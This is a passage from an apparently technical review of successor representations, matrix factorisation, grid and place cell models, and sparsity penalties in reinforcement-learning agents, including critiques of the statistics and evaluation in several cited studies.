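The researchers name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with 20 runs per group, but all four p-values they report for the factoring experiment are far too small for an exact test with 20 pairs. The test ranks the differences between paired runs by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Its most extreme result occurs when all 20 differences point the same way, which happens by chance with probability 2 × (½)²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest reported p-value is 4.59 × 10⁻¹⁸, which an exact test would need at least 59 pairs to reach.

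Treating the two groups as unpaired does not explain the p-values, since a rank-sum test with 20 runs in each group cannot give one below about 10⁻¹¹. Perhaps the test treated several measurements from each run as independent. The size of the differences in learning speed is better evidence than these p-values, but the paper shows it only in plots. None of the four tests compares the HSR factors with the one-hot code, although the trivial factorisation makes that comparison the most important one.

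### What the factors look like

To show that the factors are readable, Yu and Lengyel moved an agent in a loop through the four rooms and plotted every feature at each step. The singular vectors and the factors of the ordinary SR rose and fell together in complicated patterns. Only a few HSR factors were active at a time, and together they covered the whole floor. Many appeared as small patches on the floor plan, and the factors were especially strong at the doorways.

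These factors are quite different from the ones that Earle and colleagues found, which each covered a room and marked a doorway only through a change in the codes. The number of factors may explain some of the difference, since four factors for four rooms must each cover a large area, while 104 are enough to give each cell its own. The trivial factorisation also covers the floor evenly with only one feature active at a time, so we can learn little about the environment from a sparse, even covering when K is this large. The emphasis on doorways is more informative because the trivial factorisation treats all cells alike.

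The evidence for readability is visual. There is no score for how local the factors are, how many match a doorway, or how much they change when the algorithm starts from different random values. It would be easy to count the factors that peak at a doorway. The grid has four doorways among 104 cells, so if each of the 104 factors peaked at a random cell, about four would peak at a doorway. A count of 20, for example, that stayed about the same across random starts would be good evidence that the factors emphasise doorways. Without such a count, a reader has to rely on the factors chosen for the figures.

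Yu and Lengyel also suggest that NMF recovers the true parts that generate the HSR, citing Donoho and Stodden's work on unique factorisations. But they do not look for anchor states, and they have no independent list of true parts to compare with the factors.

### Where the doorways could come from

An agent that travels between rooms has to use the doorways, and this alone could make them prominent. On a grid where a random walk has a symmetric P, the walk visits every cell equally often in the long run, including the doorways. But an agent heading for goals in other rooms visits the doorways more often than most cells, so their columns in M have larger entries. NMF minimises the squared error, and fitting large entries reduces that error most, so it will tend to devote factors to them. A factor that fits a doorway's column is high in the states from which the agent soon reaches that doorway.

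If this is the explanation, the factors reflect something real, but counting visits would find the same doorways without factoring. The average SR provides a partial check, because it also comes from goal-directed behaviour and its doorways should also be busy, yet its factors did not show the same clear pattern. A more direct check would be to divide each column of the HSR by its sum before factoring, so that every cell counts equally as a destination. If the factors still peaked at the doorways, visit counts could not be the whole explanation.

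The options may also contribute to the factors at doorways. G(s, x) is zero unless some option can end in x. If the options end in only a few places, the product GM is already a non-negative factorisation with one part for each stopping place. Each part is the discounted chance that the current option will end there, multiplied by the visits that follow. The five-cell example has three parts, one for the door and one for each end. Eigenoptions stop at corners and, for some of the later vectors, at doorways, so NMF may recover stopping places that the researchers built into the options. This effect is weaker if the high-level policy often picks single actions, because those can end anywhere.

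The formulas printed in the appendix give even more weight to the states where options end, because they count the visit that ends an option twice, once in that option and again at the start of the next. For an agent at the door in the five-cell example, the correct expected visits are 2.91 to the door and 2.37 to each cell beside it. The double count raises the door's figure to 4.82 and leaves the others unchanged. Visits to the door then make up 51% of the sum of squared entries in the whole table, compared with 29% when each visit counts once.

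In the main text, G has an extra factor of γ, which is equivalent to a one-step pause wherever an option ends. Even with this factor, the door gets about twice as many visits as its neighbours. The rule for learning the table online counts each visit only once. So if the software follows the printed algorithm for the offline table, part of the emphasis on doorways comes from a counting error.

Factoring the HSR of a different agent from the paper could help separate these explanations. Yu and Lengyel also trained agents whose options led to randomly chosen cells, but used them only to compare learning speeds. If the factors of such an agent's HSR peaked at the random targets, the peaks would come from the options. If the factors still peaked at the doorways, the floor plan and the traffic through it would be the better explanation.

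### Other mazes and other options

The researchers repeated the moving-goal experiment, with 10 seeds, in four further environments: the four-room grid with extra barriers inside the rooms, a loop, a corridor and a maze with several pairs of bottlenecks. Agents with HSR rows transferred best in all of them. The barriers break the symmetry of the rooms, which might otherwise have made the task unusually easy. But all four tests used whole rows of the table, so they support the HSR but don't show whether its factors are readable in other environments.

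Of the options tested, eigenoptions worked best, and options with random targets were slightly worse. Covering options, which connect distant states to speed up exploration, were much worse. Each covering option can start in only one state, so the agent rarely gets to use it. While learning one, the agent is rewarded only when it reaches the option's end.

Transfer improved sharply between four and eight eigenoptions and then stayed about the same up to 32. Agents with the one-hot code became much worse as the number grew, because they had more actions to learn about in every state. Random targets did nearly as well as eigenoptions, which suggests that the HSR's advantage in learning does not depend on options that follow the structure of the rooms.

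Yu and Lengyel also used the HSR to encourage exploration, again without factoring it. One bonus they tried is the inverse of the sum of a state's row. Every row of a fully learned SR has the same sum, so this bonus works only during learning, while the rows for rarely visited states still have small sums. A second bonus, SPIE, combines where the agent is predicted to go from a state with how it tends to arrive there. In randomly generated mazes, agents that computed SPIE from the HSR covered more of the maze than those that computed it from the SR. The gap grew with maze size, and the SR agents' coverage fell steeply in the larger mazes.

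The researchers also tested options that the agent built as it explored. In a 22 × 22 maze, this agent covered the space about as well as one with ready-made eigenoptions, though the advantage over the ordinary SR was smaller across the range of maze sizes. Machado (2021) describes the same idea as a continuing cycle in which the agent uses its SR to find options, and experience from those options improves the SR. Factoring a table from such an agent would give better evidence about a learned map than factoring one computed from the floor plan, because the agent would have learned both the options and the predictions itself. But the factors might also reflect the order in which the agent explored the building.

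All these environments are small enough for a table with one row per state. Yu and Lengyel chose only such environments because a deep network's features would keep changing during training, making the effect of the HSR hard to see. They leave deep agents to future work.

Hierarchical behaviour may not require a hierarchical table. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026) argue in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary successor measures, which extend the SR to continuous spaces, implicitly contain the hierarchy. Their agent uses one learned representation both to choose subgoals and to decide how to reach them.

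An ordinary SR also contains this kind of information, because the ratio M(s, x)/M(x, x) is the expected discount when the agent first reaches x from s. G contains the same quantity for an option that ends on reaching x. For the random walk in the five-cell example, the ratio from cell 1 to the door is 2.13/3.13, or 0.68, compared with 0.81 for an agent that walks straight there. An analyst can therefore look for useful subgoals in an ordinary SR without choosing a set of options, although the ratio depends on the policy that produced the table.

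## Grid-like and place-like features: how the constraint shapes the map

In Yu and Lengyel's experiments, the floor plan, the options and the way of counting visits could each explain why the factors peak at doorways. Such explanations are easier to separate in models of the brain's navigation system, because researchers have kept the room the same and changed only the constraint on the features. Depending on the constraint, the same empty square room can give square lattices, hexagonal lattices or single patches.

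### Place cells, grid cells and one table of predictions

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in one place, or in a few. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places, which form a regular lattice across the floor. The lattice is hexagonal, meaning that each firing place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The lattices in a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Both kinds of cell are non-negative features, because firing rates cannot be negative, but grid cells are global features, since each one fires across the whole floor.

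In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed that place cells and grid cells both come from the successor representation (SR). In their model, each place cell stands for one state s′ and fires at a rate proportional to M(s, s′) when the animal is in s, so the column of M for s′ describes where the cell fires. In an open room this is a round patch, as in most recordings. If an animal always runs to the right along a track and γ is 0.9, the column for a place is 1 at that place, 0.9 one step before it, 0.81 two steps before and 0 just after it. This stretches the patch backwards along the track, an effect experimenters had already observed. The model fits less well near rewards, where it predicts larger patches than the recordings show.

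Stachenfeld and colleagues modelled grid cells as the eigenvectors of the same M. Both the eigenvectors and real grids depend on the room's walls, and the orientation of real grids varies less in square rooms than in round ones. But the lattices match poorly. In a rectangular room, an eigenvector can have different spacings along the room's length and width, while a real grid has nearly the same spacing in every direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues concluded that the model needs a further constraint, such as non-negativity. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, add that many of the eigenvectors are stripes or shapeless blobs, and that the model gives two cells per module, while a real module has thousands.

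Even if the brain does not work this way, the model shows that a single table, M, can give two very different kinds of feature. Its columns are non-negative and, unless γ is very high, local, while its eigenvectors are signed and global. A full set of either can represent any function of the state as a weighted sum.

### How non-negativity turns squares into hexagons

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of non-negativity directly. They simulated an animal wandering through a square room covered by 625 place cells, all connected to one other cell. They looked for the connection weights that make this cell's activity vary as much as possible, with the sum of the squared weights fixed. These weights are the first principal component of the place cells' activity.

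The weights formed a roughly square lattice when plotted over the room. The lattice became hexagonal when the researchers forbade negative weights, which they did because most real connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory. They measured this change with a gridness score, which is high if a pattern matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120° but not after one of 30°, 90° or 150°. Over about 1,500 simulations, the constraint raised the average score from 0.27 to 1.13, while a similar score for square lattices fell from 0.89 to 0.1.

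The simulated room had no walls, and an animal that left on one side came back in on the other. Every place was therefore equivalent, so nothing in the room determined where the lattice points went. Their spacing depended mainly on the place cells and was about 7.5 times the width (standard deviation) of a place field.

In such a room, the principal components are waves. A wave captures more variance the more strongly it contributes to the shape of a place field. Dordek and colleagues gave each field a negative ring around its positive peak, or removed the average activity in some other way. This suppresses very long waves, and the smoothness of the fields suppresses very short ones, so waves of some intermediate length capture the most variance. Waves of that length capture the same variance in any direction, but only a few of them fit a whole number of times across the room. These often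 come in perpendicular pairs, and their mixtures look like square lattices.

A wave has negative troughs, so it cannot serve as a set of non-negative weights. If only the best wavelength counts, the best non-negative replacement keeps the positive part of the pattern and sets the rest to zero. The fraction of the variance it retains equals the positive part's share of the pattern's sum of squares. In stripes and square lattices, the troughs mirror the peaks, so this fraction is exactly half.

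Three waves at 120° to each other do better, with about 64% of the squared size in the positive part. Their crests meet at the points of a hexagonal lattice, where waves of height 1 add up to 3, but their troughs never all coincide, so the sum never falls below −1.5. Dordek and colleagues found the same ranking with a narrower gap. They proved the 50% limit for stripes and squares, and their numerical search over hexagonal patterns made of a few waves reached 51%.

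Non-negative weights did not produce a lattice when the place fields were plain bell shapes with no negative ring. The strongest wave in such a field is the constant one, which already satisfies the constraint.

### Why the same constraint gives patches in NMF

Non-negativity changed the shape of these features but left them spread over the whole room, whereas in non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) it usually makes features local. The two methods differ in what else may be negative. Let X be the table of place-cell activity, with one row per moment and one column per place cell. For a single component, Dordek and colleagues' problem is equivalent to finding the best approximation

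X ≈ gJᵀ, with J ≥ 0

where J holds the weights and g the activity of the further cell at each moment. X contains negative entries because the average activity is zero, and g may be negative too. This makes it a small case of semi-non-negative factorisation, the variant that also suits a deep agent's signed successor features.

Because g can change sign, one component can describe the whole room. The cell's activity is high when the animal is near any lattice point and low between them. In an NMF of M, a part whose starting states formed such a lattice would predict the same visits from every lattice point, including those at opposite ends of the room, and no other part could subtract the errors. Splitting the lattice into separate patches reduces the error if K is large enough.

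The objective also shapes the map. Each principal component captures as much variance as possible by itself, which favours patterns that cover the whole room. NMF minimises the joint error of all K parts, so each can specialise.

Dorrell and Whittington show how much the objective matters when the features are always non-negative. They optimised a code for position, in which each cell is one feature, under four combinations of requirements. One requirement was path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. For each movement, a single fixed rule had to update the code correctly from every starting position.

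They also used two measures of how well the code distinguishes positions. With the linear measure, the score keeps rising as two codes move further apart, even if they already differ clearly. With the non-linear measure, it stops rising at that point, so the score improves mainly by separating positions that are still easy to confuse. With few cells, the results were as follows.

| Measure of separation | Without path integration | With path integration |
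|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Non-linear | Cells with several scattered patches | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more cells than positions to distinguish, all four combinations gave place cells. So the number of features can determine whether they are local. This is also a concern with the 104 factors Yu and Lengyel used for 104 states.

A sparsity constraint can have a similar effect. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, used a model to extract the features of simulated visual input that change most slowly as an animal moves. These features were grid-like and spread over many units, and a sparse-coding step then turned them into local place fields. Other patterns of movement gave cells that respond to head direction or to what the animal is looking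 at.

### Whether grids come from the task or the modeller

Several groups have trained neural networks to path-integrate and found grid-like units inside them. This looked like evidence that the task itself leads to grids. If that were true, features would be easier to read, because a unit's shape would show what function it serves in the task.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, trained recurrent networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells from the animal's velocity. In a square box, broad place fields as targets produced square lattices, while fields with a negative ring produced irregular patterns. Also requiring activity to be non-negative made the irregular patterns hexagonal. As with principal components, this happens because the constraint favours three waves at equal angles. The same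 three results appeared in a simple network that does not path-integrate, so path integration is not necessary for hexagonal patterns.

Training a network to path-integrate is not enough to produce grid-like units. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on this task, varying the architecture, the training method and the target output. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm in a box 2.2 m wide. Few contained even one unit with a high grid score, although the researchers concentrated their search on settings that had produced grids before.

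Whether the networks formed lattices depended on their training target. Those trained to output coordinates or plain bell-shaped place fields formed none. Lattices appeared only when the target was a particular kind of field with a negative ring, and the width of that field set their spacing. Nearly all of these networks had a single module, unlike the brain. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target fields varied sizes and several peaks, as real place cells have, the networks still estimated their position accurately, but the lattices disappeared. The researchers concluded that the modellers had built the known shape of grid cells into the target.

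Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) give the critics' summary of the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, Sorscher and colleagues argued that the theory had already predicted these results, that the grids tolerate changes in the width of the target fields, and that, with the right settings, bell-shaped targets can also produce lattices.

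The critics reran the new code and found that the lattices from bell-shaped targets depended on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, in this case half of them at a time. With little or no dropout, the lattices vanished but the position estimates were just as good. The critics also tested field widths from 8 to 20 cm, where the reply had shown 11 to 13 cm, and grids appeared at some widths but not others. In their networks, banning negative activity raised the scores for square lattices even more than those for hexagonal ones, although the theory had predicted that hexagonal lattices would prevail.

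In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington take a middle position. They do not regard the sensitivity to settings as fatal, since the brain might use the settings that work. They see a bigger problem in the targets, because nobody has observed place cells with the required negative ring. They also argue that path integration explains why all the grid cells in a real module share one orientation. Non-negative principal components give hexagonal lattices whose orientations fall into two groups 30° apart, and adding path integration aligns them.

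Grids can also appear without place-cell targets, as in models from Dorrell's group (2022) and Schaeffer's group (2023), which each produce several aligned modules. Both models combine path integration with non-negativity and the non-linear measure of separation. Their grids come from the task and the constraints together, so a grid-like unit is not evidence for any one of them.

A unit that looks like a grid cell may not function like one. In mice, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact impaired path integration. But according to Dorrell and Whittington, units with stripe-like patterns did the path integration in some trained networks, which did not need their hexagonal, grid-like units. Someone who took those hexagonal units to be the network's map would misunderstand how it tracks position.

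Good predictions of brain recordings are not conclusive evidence either. One group used path-integrating networks to predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex with nearly the best possible accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks of the same kinds and found that the kinds whose activity varied in more dimensions had higher published scores. They suggest this is simply because a regression can fit the recordings more easily with a more varied set of features. Their evidence is only a correlation, but the same concern applies to any test that fits a regression to a network's activity.

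### An agent that works well with signed, global features

Good performance doesn't show that an agent's features are readable. The agent that Côté-Gauthier and colleagues built on eigenvectors performs well with features that are signed and global. Each successor feature is the feature times 1/(1 − γλ), so the agent only has to fit new reward weights when the goal moves. With γ = 0.99, the value they used, this factor is 100 for a feature with λ = 1, about 9 for one with λ = 0.9, and 1 for one with λ = 0.

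The eigenvectors belong to a uniform random walk, which stays the same while the agent's behaviour changes. The agent works out what each action would be worth if it moved at random afterwards, and takes the best one. With a single goal, this is enough to reach it, because each such move leads either to the goal or to a state worth at least 1/γ times as much as the current one, and values are bounded. In the test maze, exact values would give a shortest path from every cell.

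The method can fail when there are also penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that has to walk down a narrow corridor between walls of lava to reach cheese. A randomly moving mouse would probably step into the lava, so the corridor gets a negative value and the agent never enters it. They therefore removed the lava from their maze.

The maze has 84 free cells and four actions, which makes 336 state-action pairs. The features have to cover these pairs because features of the cells alone generally cannot represent the value of each action. The goal alternated between two places and stayed in each twice. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The researchers ran each of four agents with 5 random seeds and reported the returns as curves.

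| Agent | Input | Learned during the task | Return when the goal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors computed in advance | Images | Reward weights | Brief dip, then near the maximum |
| Eigenvectors from the agent's own moves | Cell number | Transitions, reward weights | Brief dip, then near the maximum |
| SimpleSF, by Chua and colleagues | Images | Features, successor features, reward weights | Sharp drop |
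| DQN, a standard deep agent | Images | All network weights | Sharp drop |

One eigenvector agent started with a complete description of the maze and the other received its cell number, so Côté-Gauthier and colleagues treat the result as a bound on what such features can achieve. The two agents' high returns still show that good behaviour doesn't require local or non-negative features.

Readable features could have done just as well. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that the successor features have a simple formula whenever one step of the walk turns each feature into a weighted sum of the same features. If the weights form a matrix K, then

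ψ = (I − γK)⁻¹φ

In the four-room world with one state per room, four features that each mark one room meet this condition. One step turns the feature for the north-west room into 0.8 times itself plus 0.1 times the feature for each adjoining room. These features span the same space as the four eigenvectors, so the return cannot show which set an agent uses, as with the codes in the five-state world.

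It is also easy to make the features non-negative without making them readable. The constant vector is one of the eigenvectors, so adding a large enough constant to each of the others removes every negative entry without changing the values the agent can represent. The shifted features are still spread over the whole maze, and no single feature identifies a room.

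## A sparsity penalty inside a zero-shot agent

In most cases so far, researchers factored a completed table of predictions. They can also impose sparsity earlier, with a penalty on the features that a deep agent is still learning. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) added such a penalty to an existing agent with one line of code. The agent solved more tasks, and in the mazes they plotted, its estimates of where the reward lies became sharper around goals. They leave open what the individual features stand for.

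### Learning before anyone sets a task

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns from a fixed record of moves, each with a state, an action and the next state, but no rewards. Later it receives a reward function and must act well without further training or planning. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes successor features as one of the most popular frameworks for this and notes that several methods differ in their choice of the features φ.

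During training, the agent learns d features of each state, φ(s). For many weight vectors w, it also learns a policy for the reward φ·w and the successor features of that policy, since each set holds for only one policy. At test time it receives some states labelled with their rewards and finds the weights by least squares:

w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr

Here Φ has one row of features for each labelled state, and r lists the rewards for those states. The agent rescales w to length √d and follows the policy it has already learned for that w. Rescaling doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

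Nakshbandi and colleagues started from the agent that Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *TD-JEPA* (2025). One network encodes the state for control, and another, the task encoder, produces φ. A predictor takes the encoded state, an action and w, and learns by temporal-difference learning to output the successor features. A second predictor trains the task encoder in a similar way, and a penalty pushes the features to be orthonormal. Bagatella and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version with symmetric transitions, the two encoders learn a low-rank factorisation of the successor representations of all the policies. The agent therefore factors its predictions while it learns, but nothing makes the factors sparse or non-negative.

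### How dense features blur a reward

In tasks with sparse rewards, fewer than 1% of moves earn a reward. The agent in the main experiments had 10,000 labelled states and 50 features, so fewer than 100 of those states might carry a reward. The encoder has to serve every possible task, so many features represent things unrelated to the current one. Least squares still gives each of these features a weight, and Nakshbandi and colleagues argue that chance correlations with the few rewarded states make these weights noisy. The estimated reward φ·w then rises in places far from the goal.

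Even without noise, the estimated reward can be spread over too many states. Suppose a building has four rooms of 25 cells, the agent has one feature for each room, and a single cell gives a reward of 1. The best fit is an estimated reward of 0.04 in every cell of that room, so the agent has a reason to enter the room but not to go to the rewarded cell. Four eigenvectors that are constant within each room give the same estimate, since they allow the same weighted sums, and labelling more states would not help either.

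Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, call this second problem "reward blurring". They make the later features depend on the weights already found for the earlier ones. If the earlier weights place the reward in the top-left corner, for example, the later features can represent that corner in finer detail. This raised goal-reaching scores for a simulated arm by 15%, but the benefit was moderate overall, and they concluded that limited features were not the main obstacle in their environments.

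### The penalty and the effective dimension

The new penalty rescales the features of each state to length √d, which places them on a sphere, and then takes their L1 norm:

penalty = average over states of ‖√d φ(s)/‖φ(s)‖₂‖₁

The training loss includes this term multiplied by a coefficient. Because the rescaling fixes the length of a state's feature vector, the penalty can fall only if the vector becomes more concentrated on a few entries.

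Nakshbandi and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective dimension of a vector x:

d_eff(x) = ‖x‖₁² / ‖x‖₂²

On the sphere, the L1 norm equals √(d · d_eff), so a lower penalty on a state always means a lower effective dimension. In the four-room world with one state per room and d = 4, every code must have length 2.

| Features | Code of the north-west room | L1 norm | L2 norm | Effective dimension |
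|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per room | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2²/2² = 1 |
| Eigenvectors | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4²/2² = 4 |

The effective dimension equals k when k entries have the same size and the rest are zero. When the non-zero entries differ in size, it is smaller than their number. For example, the vector (1.7, 1, 0.3, 0.1) has four non-zero entries but an effective dimension of 2.4. Hoyer's sparseness contains the same information, since it equals (√d − √d_eff)/(√d − 1). The five-state example applied Hoyer's measure to the columns of Φ, whereas the new penalty scores rows, each of which describes one state.

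By itself, the penalty makes entries larger than d/‖x‖₁ grow and smaller ones shrink. For (1.7, 1, 0.3, 0.1) this threshold is 1.29, so the first entry would grow and the other three would shrink until only the first remained. The agent's prediction losses counteract this, because they can be low only if φ carries enough information.

### Why the L1 norm can choose axes

The two codes in the table differ only by a rotation, and without the sparsity penalty, TD-JEPA's training loss is the same for both. Rotating the features and the weight vectors, and adjusting the networks to match, doesn't change any of the distances in the prediction losses. The orthonormality penalty is also the same for both codes, for the same reason as in the forward-backward method.

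Other penalties that are unchanged by rotation, like the L2 norm, would not help either. Any point on a sphere can be rotated to any other, so such a penalty has the same value everywhere on the sphere. Its gradient along the sphere is therefore zero, and training with it is identical to training without it. The L1 norm does depend on the axes. It is 2 for the room features and 4 for the eigenvectors, so penalising it can favour the room features.

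With 50 features the difference can be much larger. Nakshbandi and colleagues show that randomly rotating codes with a single non-zero entry raises their effective dimension from 1 to about 2d/π, or 32 for d = 50. They do not report the effective dimension of the encoders they trained, so it is unclear how sparse the penalty made their codes.

### Sixty-five tasks

The tests covered 65 tasks in 13 domains from two standard collections, DeepMind Control and OGBench. In DeepMind Control, simulated bodies walk, run or move to a target. In OGBench, a four-legged robot called an ant navigates mazes, and a robot arm moves cubes, opens drawers and presses buttons. The agents received measurements such as joint positions instead of images.

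The average return on DeepMind Control rose from 661 to 714, out of a maximum of 1,000. The average success rate on OGBench rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. The sparse agent had a higher mean than TD-JEPA in every domain, with gains of 13 to 18 percentage points in the four ant mazes that test navigation or joining up partial routes. Some of the other gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In the point-mass domain, for example, the return rose from 479 to 523, with standard errors of 24 and 40.

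The sparse agent had the highest mean of all nine methods in nine domains. Other methods led in the remaining four.

| Domain | TD-JEPA | With the penalty | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze, exploratory data | 20.2% | 26.6% | Forward-backward, 51.6% |
| One cube | 34.2% | 46.0% | BYOL-γ, 79.4% |
| Two cubes | 3.6% | 6.4% | HILP, 20.0% |
| Scene (drawer, window and locks) | 38.4% | 43.4% | ICVF, 45.4% |

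BYOL-γ learns to predict future features under the recorded behaviour. HILP learns features whose distances reflect travel time between states, and ICVF learns from predicted values for many possible goals. The large gaps between these methods on the cube tasks suggest that the training objective can matter much more than sparsity.

The comparison with TD-JEPA also has a weakness. The scores for all eight older methods match the table that Bagatella and colleagues published, down to the rounded standard errors. Fresh runs would be unlikely to reproduce these, so the comparison probably mixes runs from two groups. For the baselines, Nakshbandi and colleagues say they tried four or six settings per domain and kept the best one for each seed. They do not list the penalty strengths they tried. If they also chose the strength by final score, the sparse agent had more chances to get a high score.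 This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the simulated quadruped's return rose from 691 to 801, about ten standard errors.

### A sharper map of the inferred reward

Nakshbandi and colleagues then plotted the estimated reward φ·w over the floor of two ant mazes. They divided the values in each map by their average over points more than 10 metres from the goal. With dense features, the estimate was high across almost the whole room containing the goal. With sparse features, it peaked at the goal and fell towards the edges of the room.

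In some episodes, the dense agent reached the goal's room and wandered without finding the goal, as one would expect from a flat estimate. In others, it circled near its starting point until time ran out. These episodes were chosen as illustrations.

For a broader test, they fitted a straight line between the estimated reward and the distance to the goal, and reported R², the share of the variation that the line explains on held-out data. For DeepMind Control, they used the true reward instead of the distance because most of its tasks have no goal position. They report a significantly higher R² for the sparse encoder in every domain they tested except the large navigation maze. In a second analysis, which varied the number of labelled states, the sparse encoder did significantly better across nearly the whole range in only six of nine domains. In the 3 × 3 button puzzle, R² was close to zero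 for both encoders.

But R² is a poor measure of sharpness. In a straight corridor 20 metres long with a goal at one end, an estimate that is 1 within a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere has an R² of only 0.14. If the estimate stays at 1 for the first five metres, R² rises to 0.56, although the map is blurrier. An estimate that falls steadily along the whole corridor has an R² of 1. The result therefore shows that the sparse encoder's estimate follows distance more closely, which could guide an agent from far away, but the evidence for sharp peaks comes from the plots. For the same reason, the failed test in the large maze does not contradict the sharp peak on its map.

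The second analysis helps to separate the two explanations for blurring. Nakshbandi and colleagues split the expected squared error into two terms:

error = (what no weighted sum of the features can fit) + σ²m/N

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, m the number of independent features and N the number of labelled states. With 50 features and 10,000 labels, the second term is only 0.5% of σ². It falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in N, but the sparse encoder's advantage stayed roughly constant as N grew. The penalty therefore seems to have changed which rewards the features can express, and chance correlations probably explain little of the difference.

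### What the penalty leaves open

Rotating the features and weights leaves every map unchanged, by the change-of-basis argument from the five-state example. A sharper map therefore shows that the features have improved as a group, but not whether any single feature has a meaning. Nakshbandi and colleagues make the same point about rotation and name the study of individual dimensions as future work.

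The agent may also have improved because the penalty changed the tasks it trained on. It draws some of its practice weight vectors from the rescaled features of recorded states. The penalty makes those vectors sparser, so the agent practises more on rewards that depend on a few features. Training an agent with the penalty but the old practice tasks would show how much of the improvement comes from this change.

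The penalty gives three kinds of freedom to features that someone might want to read:

- They can be negative. The code (−2, 0, 0, 0) incurs the same penalty as (2, 0, 0, 0), so one feature could be positive in one room and negative in another.
- Neighbouring states need not share active features. In a building with 100 cells, someone could divide the cells at random into four groups of 25 and give each group its own feature. The L1 penalty would be as low as for the four rooms, and the features would still be orthonormal. Only the prediction losses favour groups of states with similar futures.
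- They need not represent places at all. The ant's state consists of 29 numbers, including its joint angles, and a sparse feature might mark a phase of its stride.

Plotting each feature over the maze would show whether it is localised. If training with other random seeds produced similar features, that would be evidence that the axes learned under the penalty reflect structure in the data.

### Interference between states

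Sparse features can also reduce interference in agents that learn values step by step. When an agent corrects the value of one state, it also changes the values of states with overlapping features, as in the experiments of Yu and Lengyel. Interference is the unwanted part of this change. It is especially harmful in reinforcement learning because the agent uses its own estimates as targets, so an error in one state can spread to others.

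Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, compared sparse features with those of an ordinary network in four small control problems. They trained each network on recorded moves, froze its features, and let an agent learn only the weights on the last layer of 256 units. The agent learned well in all four problems with sparse features, but with ordinary features it did poorly in all four and learned nothing in one, a game of catching falling objects.

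They also looked at individual units in Puddle World, a square field where the agent has to avoid puddles. Each sparse unit they plotted responded to one part of the field, while some units of the ordinary network responded to much of it. For pairs drawn from five widely spaced states, they counted how many units were active in both states.

| Network | Average number of shared active units |
|---|---|
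| Penalty on unit activity | 8.8 |
| Dropout | 31.2 |
| No penalty | 54.0 |
| L2 penalty on connection weights | 111.5 |
| L1 penalty on connection weights | 142.5 |

An L1 penalty on the connections removes connections but does not necessarily make the features sparse, and in this case the overlap rose. The successful penalty kept each unit's average activity across many states below a chosen level. It therefore limited how widely a feature could respond, whereas Nakshbandi and colleagues' penalty limits how many features respond in one state. Liu and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on the activity itself, which helped only early in training on one problem. They suspect it left too few units active in the catching game, where only 2–3% responded to a typical input.

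More recent work reduces interference in other ways. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) found that sparse gradients matter as well as sparse features, and agents using units designed to produce both forgot less. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with few connections also have less interference between the gradients from different data points. So an agent may have little interference even if its features are unreadable.

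Sparse-TD-JEPA fits its weights at test time by exact least squares, which avoids this step-by-step interference. The interference could still affect network training, but Nakshbandi and colleagues did not measure it.

### Non-negative features learned in training

Other researchers have built non-negativity into the network itself. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) divided a layer's output into groups and applied a softmax to each, so that all entries are positive and each group sums to 1. At a low softmax temperature, one entry in each group is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Agents with this layer learned from fewer steps in simulated humanoid control and other environments, and their value estimates were more stable. Obando-Ceron and colleagues judged the layer by these improvements and did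 not test whether an entry corresponds to something a person could name.

At least for images, features can be sparse with little loss of accuracy. In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained image encoders whose features are never negative and often exactly zero. They controlled the share of zeros by choosing the distribution the features had to match. On a standard set of small photographs, classification accuracy dropped sharply only when more than about 95% of the entries were zero.

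*LpWM* (2026) uses sparse features in networks that predict the effects of an agent's actions. It examines whether the set of active features identifies a distinct regime of the dynamics while their sizes describe the state within that regime. For a walking robot, for instance, one set might be active when a foot touches the ground and another when it is in the air. A reader could then identify the regime by checking which features are active, without interpreting their exact values.

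## Factoring the hidden activity of game-playing and robot networks

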